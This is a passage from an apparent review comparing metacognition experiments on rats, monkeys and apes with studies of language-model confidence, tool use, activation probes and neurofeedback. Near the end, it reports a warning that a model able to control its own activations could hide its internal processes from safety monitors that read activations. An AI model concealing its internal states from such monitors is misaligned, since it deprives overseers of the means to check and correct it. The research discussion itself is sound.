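This explanation also predicts immediate transfer to the brightness task, which the monkeys had likewise practised before they could decline, but as a group they did not show it. The last task is the best test of private access because the monkeys chose whether to decline before they had any options to hesitate over. Its results were weaker than those of the other memory task, so the evidence that one private signal guided declining in both perception and memory is suggestive at most.

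### Rats choosing by smell

Crystal and Foote had not tested their rats with new stimuli. In 2017 Templer and two colleagues published a memory experiment with nine rats, which included transfer tests. A rat smelled an odour and later had to find the matching one among four scented cups. According to WGBH's *From Rats to Humans, a Brain Knows When It Can't Remember* (2017), the right cup held a whole Froot Loop, a wrong choice earned nothing, and a clearly marked cup for declining the test always held a quarter of one.

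Guessing among four cups earns a quarter of a Froot Loop on average, the same as declining the test, so which tests the rats declined matters more than how often they declined.

The researchers left out the odour, presented it several times or changed the delay before the memory test. Templer (2019) reports in *Slow Progress with the Most Widely Used Animal Model* that all nine rats declined the test when their memory was weak or absent and took it when their memory was stronger. An earlier study had found transfer in only two rats, in a single test that left out the item to remember. Those rats declined appropriately when they had six options but not when they had two, perhaps because the two-option task was easier and gave them little reason to decline.

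The nine rats chose whether to take a test before they encountered it, so hesitation over the cups or competition between the cups probably does not explain their choices. However, an observer could still notice the changes, which all involved the same odour-matching task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rats did not rely on one fixed cue, but it does not show that their confidence would carry over from judging smells to judging, say, the length of a noise.

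### Does trained confidence generalise?

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated on them.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested transfer between subject areas and between two kinds of judgement. A model either stated its confidence in an answer as a number or chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

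To create training examples for stated confidence, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each question several times, then calculated how often answers with a given level of agreement were right. For example, if eight out of ten answers agreed, and answers with that much agreement were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 60%. When comparing questions, it learned to choose the one on which its answers had agreed more.

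The training questions covered academic subjects, school maths and trivia. On new maths questions, the area under GPT-4.1-mini's type-2 curve rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The table shows the same area for its stated confidence on sets of questions that were not part of the training:

| | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
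|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to state confidence helped in all three new areas, though less than it had with maths. But calibration error, which fell from 0.33 to 0.20 in law, rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for misconceptions. The new questions differed from the training questions in both subject and answer format, so these results cannot separate transfer across subjects from transfer across formats.

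Practice in comparing questions did not improve stated confidence, and practice in stating confidence did not reliably improve comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model had learned two routines, not two ways to express one signal. Alternatively, part of the improvement in stated confidence may have come from using the scale better. Before training, the models mostly stated a few values such as 85%, 90% and 95%, so many right and wrong answers had the same confidence. Learning to spread these values out would help a model state confidence but would not help it choose between two questions.

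Training on both judgements gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results in the table. Joint training also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama was worse at comparing questions than after training on comparisons alone. When GPT-4.1-mini practised comparisons in only one subject, it improved little or not at all in the others. Brown's monkeys similarly transferred better after they had used the decline response in several tasks.

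Confidence that transfers from trivia to law need not come from a private signal. A model has read a lot about what people find difficult and can apply that knowledge to any subject, much as a monkey can use its own hesitation as a cue in any task. The training examples came from the model's own answers, but those answers probably also varied more on questions that are hard for everyone. Researchers could separate a private signal from general knowledge of difficulty by training one copy of the model on its own levels of agreement and another on a different model's, as Moon did with abstention, and comparing the copies in new subjects.

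Small changes can also stop training from working, as the instruction to keep replies short did in Moon's experiments. Liu and colleagues consider it unresolved whether models' metacognitive skills are general or task-specific.

### Making a test new to a language model

Brown knew every task her monkeys had practised in the study. But developers train language models on much of the world's public text, so a model may already have seen a test that researchers intend to be new. The misconception and law questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues came from sets published by 2023, before GPT-4.1-mini appeared in 2025. The confidence training did not include these questions, but the model may already have seen them, their answers or discussions of which ones were hard. It may also have read descriptions of opt-out experiments.

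One solution is to use facts that nobody had written down when training ended, such as the result of a later football match. The model cannot have memorised the result, although it might guess it. But if the question includes the date, the model can decline for that reason alone, without checking what it knows. Researchers could mix new and old questions written in the same style and test whether another program can tell them apart from the wording. If it can't, the wording is unlikely to explain why a model declines the new ones. The model must not have access to a search engine, and the researchers need to know when both its initial training and its post-training ended.

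Teaching a model invented biographies gives researchers more control, especially if two copies of the model learn different facts. Researchers could make up 200 people, then teach one copy the birthplaces of the first 100 and the other copy the birthplaces of the second 100. Both copies should also read an unrelated fact about all 200 people, so that every name is equally familiar. If the copies can tell what they know, each should answer the birthplace questions that the other declines. Because both copies see the same questions, neither wording nor general difficulty can explain the difference. Researchers should teach the birthplaces as plain statements, since question-and-answer examples could also teach a copy to answer questions about certain people.

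The response itself can be unfamiliar too. A model has seen "I don't know" after many questions, whereas a thumbs-down symbol means nothing to a monkey until it learns what the symbol does. Researchers could give a model two arbitrary symbols, one for answering and one for declining, and swap their meanings on half of the trials. Swapping the meanings also cancels out a preference for one symbol. If a model chose the first symbol 70% of the time whatever it meant, it would decline 70% of questions under one arrangement and 30% under the other. On average, it would decline 50% of questions, whether or not it could answer them.

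If the instructions explain what the symbols mean, however, a model could translate an old habit of saying "I don't know" into the new symbol. Its situation would be closer to the monkeys' if it had to work out the meanings from points won and lost on practice questions. The researchers could also use the invented birthplaces, with different facts for practice, so that the model would have encountered neither the questions nor this way of responding in its original training.

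## Seeking information before choosing

An animal that doubts its answer can sometimes find the answer before choosing, which is better than declining the test. In information-seeking experiments, researchers let the subject look before it chooses and record whether it looks more often when it lacks the answer. Language models have a similar option when they can search the web, use a calculator or ask the user a question before answering.

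### The tube task

In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid a reward in one of several opaque tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and young children choose only one. The subjects could first bend down and look through the open ends. On some trials they had watched the experimenter hide the reward, and on others they had not. Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, report that the subjects chose almost immediately when they had watched, and looked into the tubes first when they had not. Hampton and two colleagues found a similar difference in 2004 with rhesus macaques and four tubes. Most of the monkeys chose without looking if they had seen the food go in, and often made the effort to look if they had not.

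The task needs little training, so animals have few trials in which to learn a cue. As in Hampton's trials without a picture, the experimenter knows when the subject lacks the answer. But an animal could have learned to look whenever a barrier hides the tubes.

Suppose the reward is worth V, looking costs c and always reveals the reward, and a subject that doesn't look has a chance p of choosing the right tube. Looking is then worthwhile if

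V − c > pV, or c < (1 − p)V

An animal that has no idea which of four tubes holds the food has a 1/4 chance of guessing right, so looking first is worth an effort of up to three quarters of the reward. For an animal that is 99% sure, looking is worth only a hundredth of the reward. If looking becomes moderately harder, animals should therefore stop doing it when they are nearly sure but continue when they don't know where the food is. A more valuable reward should make even an animal that is nearly sure check more often. Call compared such checks to a traveller looking for a passport again, which is little trouble compared with leaving it at home.

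### Searching, reaching and curiosity

Great apes that had not seen where food was hidden sometimes chose the right tube after looking only into an empty one. They did so on 17% to 34% of trials, depending on the species, according to *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024). This is evidence against the possibility that they simply search until they see food, because an animal doing that should not choose a tube before finding the food. Apes that could interpret the sound also looked less when Call shook the tubes and the food rattled.

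Response competition could also explain the looking, if animals look by default when no tube attracts them strongly. Better food should then make a remembered tube more attractive and reduce unnecessary looks, but in Call's 2010 experiment, apes made more of these looks when the food was better. Subias and colleagues caution in their review that apes may simply enjoy looking at attractive food.

When looking took more effort, apes cut back on unnecessary looks but kept looking when they needed to. Reward learning can explain this, though Subias and colleagues argue that learned cues cannot, because cues should produce the same change whether or not the ape had seen the food go in. Suppose the reward is worth 1, and an animal has learned that choosing without looking earns 0.25 on average after a barrier blocked its view and 0.99 without a barrier. If the effort of looking reduces the value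 of the reward by 0.2, looking is worth 0.8, which is better than 0.25 but worse than 0.99. Once the animal has some experience of the extra effort, it will give up only the unnecessary looks.

Curiosity is also hard to rule out as an explanation. Peter Carruthers and David Williams suggest that an animal in this situation becomes curious about where the food is without representing its own ignorance. An animal driven by curiosity could also stop looking when looking takes too much effort.

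### Wild Japanese macaques

Subias and colleagues took the task to a free-ranging group of Japanese macaques, ten of which completed it. Instead of using a barrier, the experimenter put her finger into one tube, which made the food's location obvious, or into all four, which left it ambiguous. She changed the height of the tubes to make looking easier or harder, and used either a peanut, which the monkeys preferred, or a piece of sweet potato or carrot. The table shows how often they looked before choosing:

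| | Location obvious | Location ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to look, less preferred food | 56% | 92% |
| Harder to look, less preferred food | 29% | 73% |
| Easy to look, preferred food | 54% | 92% |
| Harder to look, preferred food | 37% | 69% |

Overall, the monkeys looked on 82% of ambiguous trials and 44% of obvious ones. When they didn't look, they found the food on about 25% of ambiguous trials, which is chance level, and on 99% of obvious ones.

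With the less preferred food, greater effort reduced the group's unnecessary looks by 27 percentage points, but it also reduced necessary looks by 19. Five monkeys tended to give up only unnecessary looks, though the drop was statistically reliable in only three of them. Better food had no reliable effect on the group, and only one monkey responded to both effort and food quality as the great apes had.

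On the obvious trials where the monkeys looked, their first look went to the right tube 95% of the time, so they had not forgotten the location. They may have been double-checking or found it hard to resist looking at food. After finding three tubes empty, they nearly always looked into the fourth instead of working out by exclusion that the food was there. An animal that searched until it saw food would do the same.

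The experimenter's hand movements differed between the two conditions, and seven of the ten monkeys had been given a few ambiguous trials in an earlier study, so they could have learned to use her movements as a cue for when to look. The results still show that selective looking doesn't depend on extensive laboratory training.

### Looking for the missing fact

A stricter test is whether an animal looks for the particular fact it lacks. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, gave nine capuchins a choice of three cups, each with a compartment on top and another underneath. One cup had food in the top, one in the bottom, and the best choice had food in both. A monkey could see into the top by standing up and into the bottom by crouching. It needed to stand if it had watched the experimenter fill only the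 bottom compartments, and to crouch if it had watched her fill only the top ones.

The capuchins peeked more often when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent. But they did not stand more when they had missed the top compartments or crouch more when they had missed the bottom ones. Some had started peeking before the experimenter finished filling the cups, so the researchers repeated the test, keeping the cups too far away to see into until she had finished. The monkeys still didn't match their posture to what they had missed.

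In another experiment, 16 capuchins sometimes had to find the one cup without a lid when all four contained food. They peeked more when covers hid the cups, and they seemed to stand more often than they crouched, although only crouching could show them food. This is evidence that they were not simply looking for food. But again, they did not adjust their posture to the information they were missing.

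Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge without knowing what would fill it. The evidence for both parts of this conclusion is limited. The monkeys always encountered the opaque cups or covers after several sessions without them, so the novelty may have made them peek. And those that peeked in the right way were not reliably more accurate (58% against 48% in the first experiment). The monkeys may have known what information they lacked but not which posture would reveal it.

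### Do models use tools when they need them?

For a language model, a question it cannot answer alone is the equivalent of food in an unknown tube. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, identified such questions separately for four small open models. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted it as needing a tool if it failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 sums and a search engine for 817 factual questions. From their counts we can calculate how often each model used the tool:

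| | Sums, tool needed | Sums, not needed | Facts, tool needed | Facts, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

With one exception, the models used tools more often when they needed them than when they didn't, but this difference was mostly smaller than in the macaques. The models didn't search on most of the factual questions they couldn't reliably get right on their own. Qwen3-8B also overused the calculator, calling it for 45% of the sums it always got right without it.

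A long sum looks hard, so a model could learn to use the calculator for long sums without checking its own ability. The difficulty of a factual question is less obvious from its wording, although some topics may have been paired with searches in training. Because the four models failed on different questions, researchers could test whether each model's tool calls match its own failures more closely than the other models' failures.

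Instructions also affect whether a model uses a tool. When Cheng and colleagues had the models state whether they needed a tool before deciding whether to use one, the decisions changed on 18% to 49% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions, and then never searched.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.5, and compared their choices with the results of always or never using a tool. One task was to describe 500 people, products and other things from real chats. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and Llama 3.2 3B always did, so their searching did not depend on how well they could describe an item without it. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. Searching for the best 39%, chosen in hindsight, would have raised its score to 0.94.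 That figure overstates the possible improvement, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the hindsight score takes the better of two.

Some of the calls look like a habit of using any available tool. Llama 3.2 3B used a calculator on 97% of one set of maths problems, although doing so lowered its accuracy from 18% to 2%. Selective searching, by contrast, could come from instructions. Gemma 3 27B was instructed to search only when it needed external information, much as Smith's group told people when to use the third response. A model that follows this instruction still has to estimate what it knows, but we can't tell whether it would do so without being told. Gemma searched for 92% of the items despite the instruction.

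### Knowing whether a search will help

In the tube task, looking into the right tube always reveals the food, but a web search may return nothing useful or something misleading. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue", it described the colour correctly from memory. After a search, it wrote about football clubs instead, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

The questions a model is least sure of are therefore not always the ones it should look up. Suppose a search would raise its chance of being right from 20% to 25% on an obscure question and from 60% to 90% on an easier one. If the model can make only one search, it should look up the easier question.

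*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) measured the gain from searching by running an AI agent several times from the same starting point, with and without permission to search. On 400 questions, searching raised the agent's success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% but used over six times as much text. On a larger set, the gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. A model's forecasts, once corrected using past results, helped predict which questions the agent would get right, but explained less than 2% of the variation in the gain from searching. An agent that searches badly may therefore be misjudging the search engine rather than its own knowledge.

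Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) paired answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from about 56% to 69% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Most of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Abstention in the other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

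Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search when it doesn't improve a model's answers. The accuracy of one model, o4-mini, levelled off at about seven permitted searches, while the cost of each correct response kept rising as more were allowed. Searching can still be useful when a question is unanswerable, because the model may find evidence that nobody knows the answer. Models declined to answer more often when the search results contained such evidence.

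### Raising the price of a search

Wu and colleagues tested whether charging for searches reduces only the unnecessary ones. They told models the price of each search and gave them a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. When the prompt did not state how many more searches they could afford, none of them controlled their spending. The searches they made were often not the most useful ones, so higher prices did not reliably remove only unnecessary searches. However, the models saw one question at a time, while the ideal allocation relied on knowing the results for all 500, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have fallen short of it.

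Real searches are usually cheap. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of the search tools built into GPT and Claude models, found that the models made roughly one search per question, at an average cost of about one cent. At that price, frequent searching may be sensible. The additional text can cost more than the search itself. In their main comparison, Ning and colleagues deduct half a percentage point of accuracy for every 1,000 tokens. On their 400-question test, searching every time raises accuracy by 4.2 points, but the deduction for the extra text is 2.9 points, which leaves a net gain of only 1.3 points over never searching.

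Developers can also train models to respond to penalties. *ESearch-R1* (2025) describes an agent that looks for objects and loses reward when it moves or asks a question, with a larger penalty for each further question. The agent's sensitivity to these penalties could therefore come from reward alone.

### Asking the user

Clarifying questions are more informative than the capuchins' searches in the cups because their wording shows which fact the model is looking for. A model that responds to AbstentionBench's prednisone question by asking for the dog's weight has identified the missing fact. As with abstention, though, it can do this without checking its own knowledge. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites work by Suri and colleagues that separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions.

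In the experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people asked more clarifying questions when they were less certain, especially when a complete answer would have been costly to give. Researchers could also vary uncertainty and cost for language models, using facts that only some of the models know. A model that monitors its own knowledge should ask for the facts it lacks. As asking becomes more costly, the first questions it drops should be about facts it already knows.

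## Confidence signals recorded in brains and in language models

Behavioural experiments do not show which signal makes a subject decline, bet low or look for more information. Neuroscientists can search for that signal directly by recording from an animal's neurons while it makes a decision, and researchers can similarly read the internal activations of an open language model. In both cases they have found activity that predicts whether an answer will be right, but showing that the subject uses this activity is harder.

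### Statistical confidence and its signature

Studies of neurons often start from a definition of confidence that does not mention feelings or self-knowledge. *Statistical confidence* is the probability that a choice is correct, given the evidence inside the subject when it chooses:

confidence = P(choice is correct | internal evidence)

In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) contrast this ideal with shortcuts such as judging confidence from the size of the sensory signal alone.

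As an invented example, suppose an animal judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. Its perception is noisy, so the same motion can produce any of four levels of internal evidence. When the dots drift right, the levels are this common:

| | Strongly left | Weakly left | Weakly right | Strongly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (few dots move together) | 9% | 31% | 40% | 20% |
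| Easy (many dots move together) | 1% | 9% | 20% | 70% |

Leftward motion produces the mirror image, and hard and easy trials are equally common in both directions. The animal chooses the side that its evidence favours. Across all trials, strong evidence is right 90% of the time, since (20 + 70)/(20 + 70 + 9 + 1) = 0.9, and weak evidence is right 60% of the time. If the animal cannot tell hard trials from easy ones, its statistical confidence is therefore 90% when the evidence is strong and 60% when it is weak. Its average confidence works out as follows:

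| | Right choices | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70% | 67% |
| Easy | 83% | 63% |

As the task gets easier, confidence rises on correct choices and falls on wrong ones. It falls on wrong ones because, when the dots clearly drift right, the animal errs only if noise pushes its evidence to the left, and noise rarely pushes it far. Errors on easy trials therefore come mostly from weak evidence, which produces low confidence. Researchers look for this pattern as a signature of statistical confidence.

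A system can show the signature without monitoring itself. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) distinguishes observers who calculate the probability of being correct from those who go by the strength of the evidence or by cues in the stimulus. In the example, going by the strength of the evidence would produce the same signature, and a motion detector with a dial could do that. An animal's hesitation could also produce the signature if weak evidence slows the animal down.

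Even an animal that perfectly calculates its chance of being right may not show the signature. Suppose the animal can also see whether a trial is hard or easy. When the evidence is weak, its confidence is then 56% on hard trials and 69% on easy ones, and when the evidence is strong, its confidence is 69% on hard trials and 99% on easy ones. Its average confidence on errors now rises from 59% on hard trials to 72% on easy ones. People can show this pattern too. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, reanalysed a motion task in which a typical participant's confidence on errors rose as the motion got stronger.

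### Rats that wait for a reward

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort odours into two categories, and made the task harder by using odours near the boundary between them. They recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe. Many neurons fired at rates that closely matched the predictions of a model of statistical confidence.

Learned links between odours and rewards could not readily explain the match between the neurons' firing and statistical confidence. A neuron that reflected only how often an odour had led to reward would fire equally on right and wrong choices about that odour, whereas statistical confidence is usually lower on wrong choices.

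The researchers also delayed the reward, so each rat had to decide how long to wait without knowing whether any was coming. The rats waited longer when the model predicted higher confidence. Middlebrooks and Marc Sommer report that the neurons' activity predicted whether a rat would give up waiting after a wrong choice. Waiting time seems to be a good measure of confidence in rats. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* found that it reflected confidence much more faithfully than reaction time did.

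However, a rat that is more likely to be right is also more likely to be fed, so the neurons might have reflected expected reward rather than confidence. Experimenters could separate the two by varying the size of the reward. A 60% chance of two drops of water yields 1.2 drops on average, while a 90% chance of one drop yields 0.9. A neuron that tracks expected reward should therefore fire more in the first case, and one that tracks confidence should fire more in the second.

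In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues set a higher standard for signals that could support metacognition. The signal should arise whatever the source of the information and inform more than one kind of behaviour. This standard is the neural counterpart of a transfer test. It would exclude a neuron that responds only to ambiguous odours, but a general signal of expected reward could still meet it.

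### A sure reward after the decision

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, recorded from neurons in two macaques as they judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys watched the dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, waited, and then answered by looking at one of two targets. On half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Looking at it always earned a reward about 80% as large as the one for a right answer. Ignoring the short time-out for errors, a monkey did better by answering than by choosing the third target only if its chance of being right was above about 80%.

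The monkeys chose the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were more accurate when they turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't available. This difference remained when the experimenters replayed identical patterns of dots, so the monkeys must have used something internal that varied from trial to trial.

The researchers recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps to plan eye movements. Each neuron fires more as evidence builds up for looking at one target, and less as evidence builds up for the opposite one. On trials when the monkey went on to choose the sure reward, firing settled at an intermediate rate before the third target appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether it would have that option.

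Firing varied significantly less between trials than it would have if the intermediate average had come from high firing on half of the trials and low firing on the rest. Even after Kiani and Shadlen removed the effect of the motion, the remaining fluctuations in a neuron's firing helped predict whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

They explain these results with a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a limit or the dots disappear. The sign of the accumulated evidence determines the choice. The size of the evidence and the time it took to accumulate determine the chance of being right, since slow accumulation suggests weak motion. In the model, the monkey takes the sure reward whenever that chance is below a fixed level. After the researchers fitted three parameters to other parts of the data, the model accurately predicted how much better the monkeys would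 do when they turned down the sure reward.

Kiani and Shadlen argue that this makes a metacognitive explanation unnecessary, because a monkey could learn through reward to look at the sure target whenever these neurons fire at an intermediate rate. Response competition could also explain the behavior. All three targets were visible when the monkey moved its eyes, so it might have chosen the sure target by default when neither direction had much support. The recordings therefore identify a private signal that predicts opting out, but that signal may only be the strength of the evidence for each answer.

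### Changing the evidence with electrical pulses

Recordings show only that neural activity and confidence vary together. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (*Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, 2014) tested whether neural activity affects confidence by passing weak electrical pulses through 63 sites in two motion-sensitive areas of visual cortex. Neurons near each site responded most strongly to one direction of motion. Stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to rightward motion, for example, makes a monkey choose "right" more often.

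The pulses acted much like a change in the dots themselves. When the dots moved in the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, the monkeys took the sure reward less often than without stimulation, and when the dots moved the opposite way, they took it more often. Across sites, the shift in choices and the shift in sure bets correlated at 0.87. Although the pulses are unnatural, they did not make the monkeys generally unsure, since the monkeys took the sure reward slightly less often overall with stimulation than without it.

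A much stronger current, which activates neurons with many different preferences, made the monkeys less accurate and raised the share of trials on which they took the sure reward from 45% to 49%. This control shows that the monkeys could express lower confidence when stimulation disrupted their decisions.

Fetsch and colleagues conclude that the same sensory evidence supports both choice and confidence. Stimulation often led the monkeys into errors, yet they wagered as if they had seen different dots. A monitor that relies on the same corrupted evidence as the decision cannot detect the corruption. A later study, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, silenced neurons in one of these areas with light instead of stimulating them. This also biased choice and confidence, but the effect soon wore off.

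### Neurons between the decision and the bet

Middlebrooks and Sommer recorded activity in the frontal cortex of the two macaques that bet on their eye movements. They looked for activity that linked a decision to an appropriate bet. To do this, they compared trials with the same right answer but different bets, using activity recorded between the answer and the appearance of the bet targets.

| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons that differed between high and low bets |
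|---|---|---|
| Frontal eye field | 87 | 0 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 112 | 4 |
| Supplementary eye field | 133 | 20 |

Chance would produce about six such neurons in the supplementary eye field and five or six in the prefrontal cortex, so only the supplementary eye field count clearly exceeds chance. Neurons there fired an average of 23.6 times a second before high bets and 21.3 times before low ones. Middlebrooks and Sommer also checked whether this activity reflected expected reward. If it did, it should have been the same before all high bets, whether the answer was right or wrong. Instead, activity on high-bet trials differed between right and wrong answers from soon after the target appeared until the betting stage.

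This makes it unlikely that the neurons were simply signaling reward, but they, like the bets, might have reflected how faint the target looked. The experiment therefore found a signal that connects decisions with bets, but did not show whether the signal is about the monkey's answer or the target.

The signal began before the monkey reported its decision, and 15 of the 20 neurons also carried information about whether the decision was right. Middlebrooks and Sommer suggest that a decision signal may gradually turn into a metacognitive one.

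### A second process or another reading of the same signal?

In many models of decision-making, evidence for each answer accumulates separately, and the first total to reach a fixed limit determines the choice. The winning total is therefore always the same at the moment of choice, so only the losing total can indicate how likely the choice is to be right. If these models are right, the neurons that support the chosen answer cannot indicate confidence, although they should if confidence is another reading of the decision signal.

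Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this with recordings of 54 to 203 neurons at a time from the lateral intraparietal area. They counted each neuron's impulses from 150 to 50 milliseconds before the eye movement and calculated the weighted sum that best predicted whether the choice would be right. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the trials and tested them on the rest. The neurons distinguished right from wrong choices better when they were on the winning side, with an area under the curve of 0.72, than when they were on the losing side. The monkey's eye position, which might also have predicted whether the choice was right, reached only 0.57.

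These neurons do reach a standard level before a choice, but only on average. Some fire more after strong motion and others more after a long decision. An invented pair of neurons, A and B, illustrates how one group can hold two kinds of information:

| Choice | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, after strong motion | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Left, after weak motion | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
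| Right | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The sum indicates whether the monkey will look left. Once it has chosen left, the difference, but not the sum, indicates how likely that choice is to be correct. In the real recordings, the weights for predicting choice and those for predicting correctness were also quite different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of weights and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.25 in absolute value. The two kinds of information appeared at about the same time, 165 and 187 milliseconds after the motion began, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

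These findings count against a monitor that can start only after a decision is finished. A second process is still needed, because some part of the brain has to combine the neurons' activity in the right way and convert the result into a chance of being right. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* points out that we lack a plausible account of how individuals learn that conversion. Rats' orbitofrontal cortex may contribute to this stage, since inactivating it disrupts their waiting but not the accuracy of their choices.

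A shared signal could also emerge without a dedicated monitor. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that learned to make perceptual decisions and to opt out for a small reward. It came to represent both decisions and confidence with one variable. Confidence is therefore most likely read from the decision signal at first, and further processes then turn it into behaviour.

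### Reading likely correctness from a language model

A probe on a language model works in the same way as Zylberberg and Shadlen's weighted sum. Researchers ask the model many questions, mark its answers and record the activations at one layer of the network. If a is the list of activations, the probe estimates the chance of a right answer as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Here w · a is the weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. The researchers choose w and b to fit the marked answers, then test the probe on new questions.

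Researchers can record a language model's activations at the end of the question, which corresponds to a prospective judgement, or at the end of the answer, which corresponds to a retrospective one. A probe on the question can detect whether the topic is familiar or the problem is hard, and a probe on the answer can also detect how well that answer fits what the model has stored. If a model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, only a probe on the answer could distinguish the two cases, because the activations at the end of an identical question are the same each time.

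A probe can score highly without having found self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 80% of geography questions correctly but only 20% of questions about minor politicians, and the test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic will reach an area under the curve of 0.80 overall, but will do no better than chance within either topic. Testing the probe on topics absent from its training removes this shortcut, although a more general cue, such as an unfamiliar name, could still help it on the new topics.

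Something similar probably happened in the comparison by Ashuach and colleagues. Across all their questions, probes on other models' activations did about as well as probes on a model's own activations, which suggests that the probes mostly detected how hard a question was. The monkey recordings have a milder version of this problem, because strong motion makes a right choice more likely. But even when the motion was equally strong, the chance of being right predicted from the recordings was higher for right choices than for wrong ones.

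A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct does not necessarily measure the model's own confidence. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues in which language models consistently produced false statements with high certainty, across models and tasks. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong could learn to flag such errors, perhaps from their topics, while the model remained certain. The probe's estimate would then be more accurate than the model's confidence.

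### When a probe and a model's statements disagree

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have found information inside models that their statements and abstentions do not fully express. For instance, reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems and still attempt the unsolvable ones. This does not necessarily mean that such a model knows its answer is wrong and fails to admit it.

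The comparison somewhat favors the probe, however, because researchers fit it to many answers marked right or wrong, whereas the model may never have learned to convert its activations into a percentage. Part of the gap between probes and stated confidence may therefore reflect a lack of training, which would fit the improvement that Steyvers and colleagues saw after training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. A better comparison would train the model to state its confidence on the same questions used to train the probe. If the probe still did better on new questions, the activations would contain information that the model had not learned to report even with equal training.

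### Neurofeedback for language models

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested more directly whether models can report what happens inside them. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person sees a measure of her own brain activity and tries to change it. They chose a direction in the model's activations, meaning a weighted sum of them. The prompt gave example sentences, each labeled according to the model's activity along that direction. The model then had to report the label for a new sentence, or control its activity to match a requested label.

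Models could report and control their activations along a given direction to some extent. How well they did depended on the number of examples, how much of the variation in the activations the direction accounted for, and whether it had a recognisable meaning. The directions they could report or control covered only a small part of the space of possible activations, so Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small subset of their internal activity. They also warn that a model able to control its activations might hide its internal processes from safety systems that read activations.

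Because meaning affects the reports, they may have a simpler explanation than privileged access. If a direction separates cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, a model can work out the label from the sentences alone. The most relevant direction for uncertainty monitoring would be one that predicts whether the model's own answer is right, on questions where its successes and failures differ from those of other models.

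### Information that nobody reads

A signal that an experimenter can decode from neurons or from a model's activations may have no effect on what the animal or model does. Similarly, an engineer could estimate a car's speed from the vibration of its windscreen, but the speedometer does not use that vibration. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge this problem in their own results. Their monkeys never had to report confidence, so the signal could not have been a plan for a bet, but there was also no behaviour to compare it with.

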